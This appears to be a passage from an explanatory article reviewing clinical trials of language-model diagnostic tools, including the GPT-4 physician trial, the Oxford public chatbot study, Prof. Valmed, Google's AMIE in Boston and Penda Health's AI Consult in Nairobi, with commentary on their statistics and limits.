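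Adam Rodman co-authored the *Science* study in which o1 beat two physicians on emergency records. In an interview with Narang (2026) for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, he says the result validates the model's diagnostic performance but does not mean that installing the model would change patient care.

### Physicians with GPT-4

The best-known trial dates from late 2023 and tested a model that is long out of date. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 25 of 50 American physicians to use GPT-4. Both groups could use ordinary resources such as Google or a medical reference site. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six unpublished written cases, which researchers later gave to o1-preview. For each case, the physicians filled in a grid with three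 possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps.

Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the six cases three times with a zero-shot prompt, and it scored 92%, well above the physicians who had access to it.

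One explanation is that the physicians did not know how to use GPT-4. Of the 50, 29 had never used a chatbot of this kind or used one less than once a month, and nobody trained them. The research team, by contrast, had refined its own prompt over several drafts. Goh and colleagues favour this explanation, but their data barely support it. Among physicians who used chatbots at least monthly, those with GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it, while the other physicians showed no gain. The intervals for these two differences (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7) overlap heavily.

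Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which a physician settles on a diagnosis early and discounts whatever contradicts it. This is plausible because physicians form hypotheses within minutes, but the trial did not test it. The researchers saved the physicians' chats with GPT-4, and comparing those with the completed grids would show how often physicians rejected a correct suggestion. They report only that every physician whose chat was still available had used the model.

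The scoring may also have favored GPT-4. The rubric appears to total 19 points, because almost all the published medians and quartiles match a whole or half number of points out of 19. If so, 12 points went to findings for and against the three diagnoses and only 2 to the final diagnosis. Empty boxes earned no points, and GPT-4 fills every box in seconds, whereas a physician with ten minutes per case may not list the evidence against a diagnosis she considers unlikely. The gap between 74% and 92% is three and a half points, which could arise without any difference in the final diagnosis.

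This would help explain why GPT-4 scored so high alone, but not why physicians gained so little from access to it, since they could have copied its thorough answers into the grid. Most evidently did not, perhaps because of inexperience, distrust or confidence in their own view.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients use a chatbot's knowledge less effectively than physicians do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford randomly assigned 1,298 people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally consult. Each participant read a description of an illness, then had to name conditions that could explain it and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The chatbots were off-the-shelf models given no worked examples, so this was zero-shot use.

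The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Participants often omitted important details, and when a model mentioned the right condition, they often left it out of their final answer. In one pair of chats, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

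The participants were not ill, and real patients might describe their own symptoms better than ones they have read about. Even so, the study is direct evidence that a chatbot's value to patients should not be inferred from its exam score. Neither medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures.

### Certified software in rheumatology

Prof. Valmed, a diagnostic assistant built on a language model, has been legal to sell for medical use in the European Union since March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a randomised trial in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three cases from published reports, first unaided and then with either Prof. Valmed or their usual sources.

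Philipps University Marburg's registration, *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, describes the product as retrieval-augmented, meaning that a program looks up relevant medical texts and passes them to the model with the question. Retrieval is compatible with zero-shot use because it requires no solved cases, but the answers depend on the maker's library as well as on the model.

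The figures below combine MedPage Today's account with Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual sources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis correct, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% | – |
| Top diagnosis correct, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
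| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |

The software halved the time and left accuracy unchanged. The 10-point lead on the three-diagnosis measure was not statistically significant. The likely reason for the poor accuracy differs from the one in the GPT-4 trial, where physicians fell well short of what the model could do alone. In this study, physicians using the software did exactly as well as the software alone, and the researchers found substantial over-reliance on it and little under-reliance. Better use of the software would hardly have helped, because the software alone did no better than a doctor with a search engine.

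Physicians were also more confident than their results justified. In the Prof. Valmed group, average confidence rose from 39% before using the software to 57% afterwards, while accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Yesil Science concludes that such software risks producing "rapid, highly confident errors". But the control group was overconfident too, and its confidence did not differ significantly from that of the software group. A tool that gives the same accuracy in half the time is useful if doctors spend the saved time on patients. However, the study covered only three rare diseases, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists, so it can't show whether the time saving would hold in routine practice.

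### The average over many studies

Single trials with a handful of cases are easily misread, so researchers pool them. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) combined 15 studies covering 498 physicians and found that help from a language model improved diagnostic accuracy by a Hedges' g of 0.20. This measure expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread:

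g = (average with the model − average without it) / standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. The updated version, as Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports, covers 42 studies up to June 2026 and gives 0.22, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, the average physician with a model would then outscore about 59% of physicians without one.

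The GPT-4 trial is consistent with this average, even though it found no significant improvement. Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 16.2 points when planning the trial, so a g of 0.22 would be a gain of about 3.6 points, which is within their confidence interval of −4 to 8. They had recruited enough physicians to detect a gain of 8 points, so they would probably have missed a gain half that size.

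Benefits varied widely between the 42 studies behind this average, and most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings. The studies also mix general models such as GPT-4 with systems built for medicine, so the average is not an estimate for zero-shot models alone. It measures the accuracy of diagnoses and does not show whether anyone's health improved.

### Google's chatbot in a Boston clinic

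Google's AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. The journal version appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Peter Brodeur also led the *Science* study.

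Adults with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. The chatbot took a history, using a running list of possible diagnoses to choose its next question, then named conditions the patient might raise with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning, so it was close to zero-shot, although clinicians helped refine its instructions. After 50 chats the team switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow.

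An internist watched every chat live, with instructions to step in if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No one had to step in. Of the 100 patients who finished a chat, 98 also attended their appointment.

Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging but doesn't rule out considerable harm. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% interval at 3 divided by the number of trials, so the true rate could be as high as 3%. The preprint also reports three remarks in which supervisors corrected or clarified something without stopping the chat, including one about a past operation that AMIE had described as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number of chats that supervisors corrected or added to as high as six in the published version.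 A clinic that used AMIE without a live supervisor would have had nobody to make those corrections.

To judge accuracy, three internists reviewed each patient's record eight weeks later and agreed on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases, and its top choice was right in 55. These figures probably overstate AMIE's accuracy somewhat. In 52 cases the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement because no diagnostic test had confirmed it, and the doctors had often read AMIE's list before they saw the patient. If a doctor adopted AMIE's suggestion and nothing later contradicted it, the suggestion would count as correct. AMIE was more accurate in these 52 cases than in the 46 where a test had confirmed the diagnosis, although this may also be because minor illnesses that need no test are easier to diagnose.

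The same problem affects the comparison with doctors, because they could draw on AMIE's interview as well as their own examination. The study therefore doesn't compare AMIE with doctors working without it. Other physicians, who rated the diagnoses and plans without knowing their source, found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

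The study had no comparison group of patients who skipped the chat. Doctors who read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and patients viewed AI more favourably after the chat than before, but neither result shows that patients got better care. The study also cannot show that AI improves relationships between patients and physicians, although the title of Schaekermann's announcement suggests it could. The sample was selective because patients needed a computer and an English-language record, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Google's parent company funded the study.

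### A second reader in Nairobi

The largest randomised test took place in Kenya, where patients in primary care often see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. When an officer fills in a patient's notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads them and shows a green, yellow or red signal with its advice, which the officer can ignore.

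Penda and OpenAI published a study of nearly 40,000 visits in July 2025. It reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. The study measured the quality of care. A separate trial, which NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) announced on 26 June 2026, mainly tested whether patients recovered better.

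In that trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had learned from the tool could apply that knowledge to patients seen without it. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians who did not know the officer's group decided which events counted.

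Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not demonstrate a benefit.

The raw rates slightly favour the officers without the tool, and the adjusted ratio favours those with it. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is the adjusted figure. Adjustment can reverse a comparison when the groups are unevenly spread over clinics, as they were here. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

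| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 25 of 500 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 44 of 1,500 (2.9%) | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic but looks worse overall because more of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. The adjusted estimate is therefore better, but it is uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues put the effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. They had planned for a drop from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic because failure also depends on whether patients can afford their medicine and remember to take it. WNYC reports that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to show a benefit.

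The officers' notes did improve. A panel that reviewed 2,000 visits was more likely to rate the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) as appropriate when the officer had the tool. Part of this may be better writing, since officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record without any change in what happened to the patient.

The most useful finding for anyone designing such a system is how the officers responded to the warnings. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and unsafe to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Officers may sometimes have known something about the patient that the record lacked, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the 716.

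AI Consult was not zero-shot. Its instructions contained worked examples and referred to Kenya's national guidelines, although the model had not been fine-tuned. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

### What a trial cannot separate

A trial compares people who have a tool with people who don't, so it measures the combined effect of the tool's content, its design and its users' habits. If the Nairobi officers wrote better notes because a red signal made them stop and reread what they had typed, a program that showed red signals at random might have produced part of the improvement without any medical knowledge. The trial had only two groups. A third group, given random signals, could have shown how much of the benefit came from the advice itself.

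Disappointing results are just as ambiguous. A model that reasoned perfectly would not help patients if officers ignored it, and in Nairobi they fully followed the advice in only one in five red alerts. The GPT-4 trial likewise provides little evidence of how GPT-4 reached its diagnoses. Finding that out still requires experiments that alter the evidence given to the model.

### Whether better outcomes would be enough

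If a trial showed that patients recover better with a model, a hospital might reasonably question whether it needs to know how the model works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered its mechanism, and hospitals let physicians practise without proof that their stated reasons are their real ones. An outcome trial can also show that a model relying on a shortcut is useless, even if it doesn't identify the shortcut. A model that detects collapsed lungs only by spotting chest drains could have a high AUC, but it would not help patients in a trial, because the doctors who inserted the drains already know the diagnosis.

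However, models change every few months, unlike drugs. Google changed AMIE's underlying model partway through the AMIE study. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do, and GPT-4o had successors before the paper appeared. If only outcomes counted as evidence, each new version would need a new trial, and by WNYC's figure each trial might need more than a hundred thousand patients.

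Average outcomes can also hide a harmful mechanism. Suppose a model responds mostly to age and is used in a clinic where doctors order too few tests for older patients. Its alarms would lead to more tests for those patients, and the average outcome might improve even if the model falsely reassured younger ones. In a clinic that already tests older patients thoroughly, the false reassurance would remain without the benefit. A trial in the first clinic would not reveal this risk unless researchers also checked what the model responded to or counted missed diagnoses by age.

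A good outcome trial should be enough to justify using the same version of a tool on similar patients, with monitoring for rare harms. It is not enough to justify a new version, a different population or use without a clinician. For those decisions, checking which findings the model relies on is an easier safeguard, and it does not require proof that the model reasons like a doctor. The Nairobi trial did not show that patients recovered better, so it does not yet raise the question of whether good outcomes are enough.
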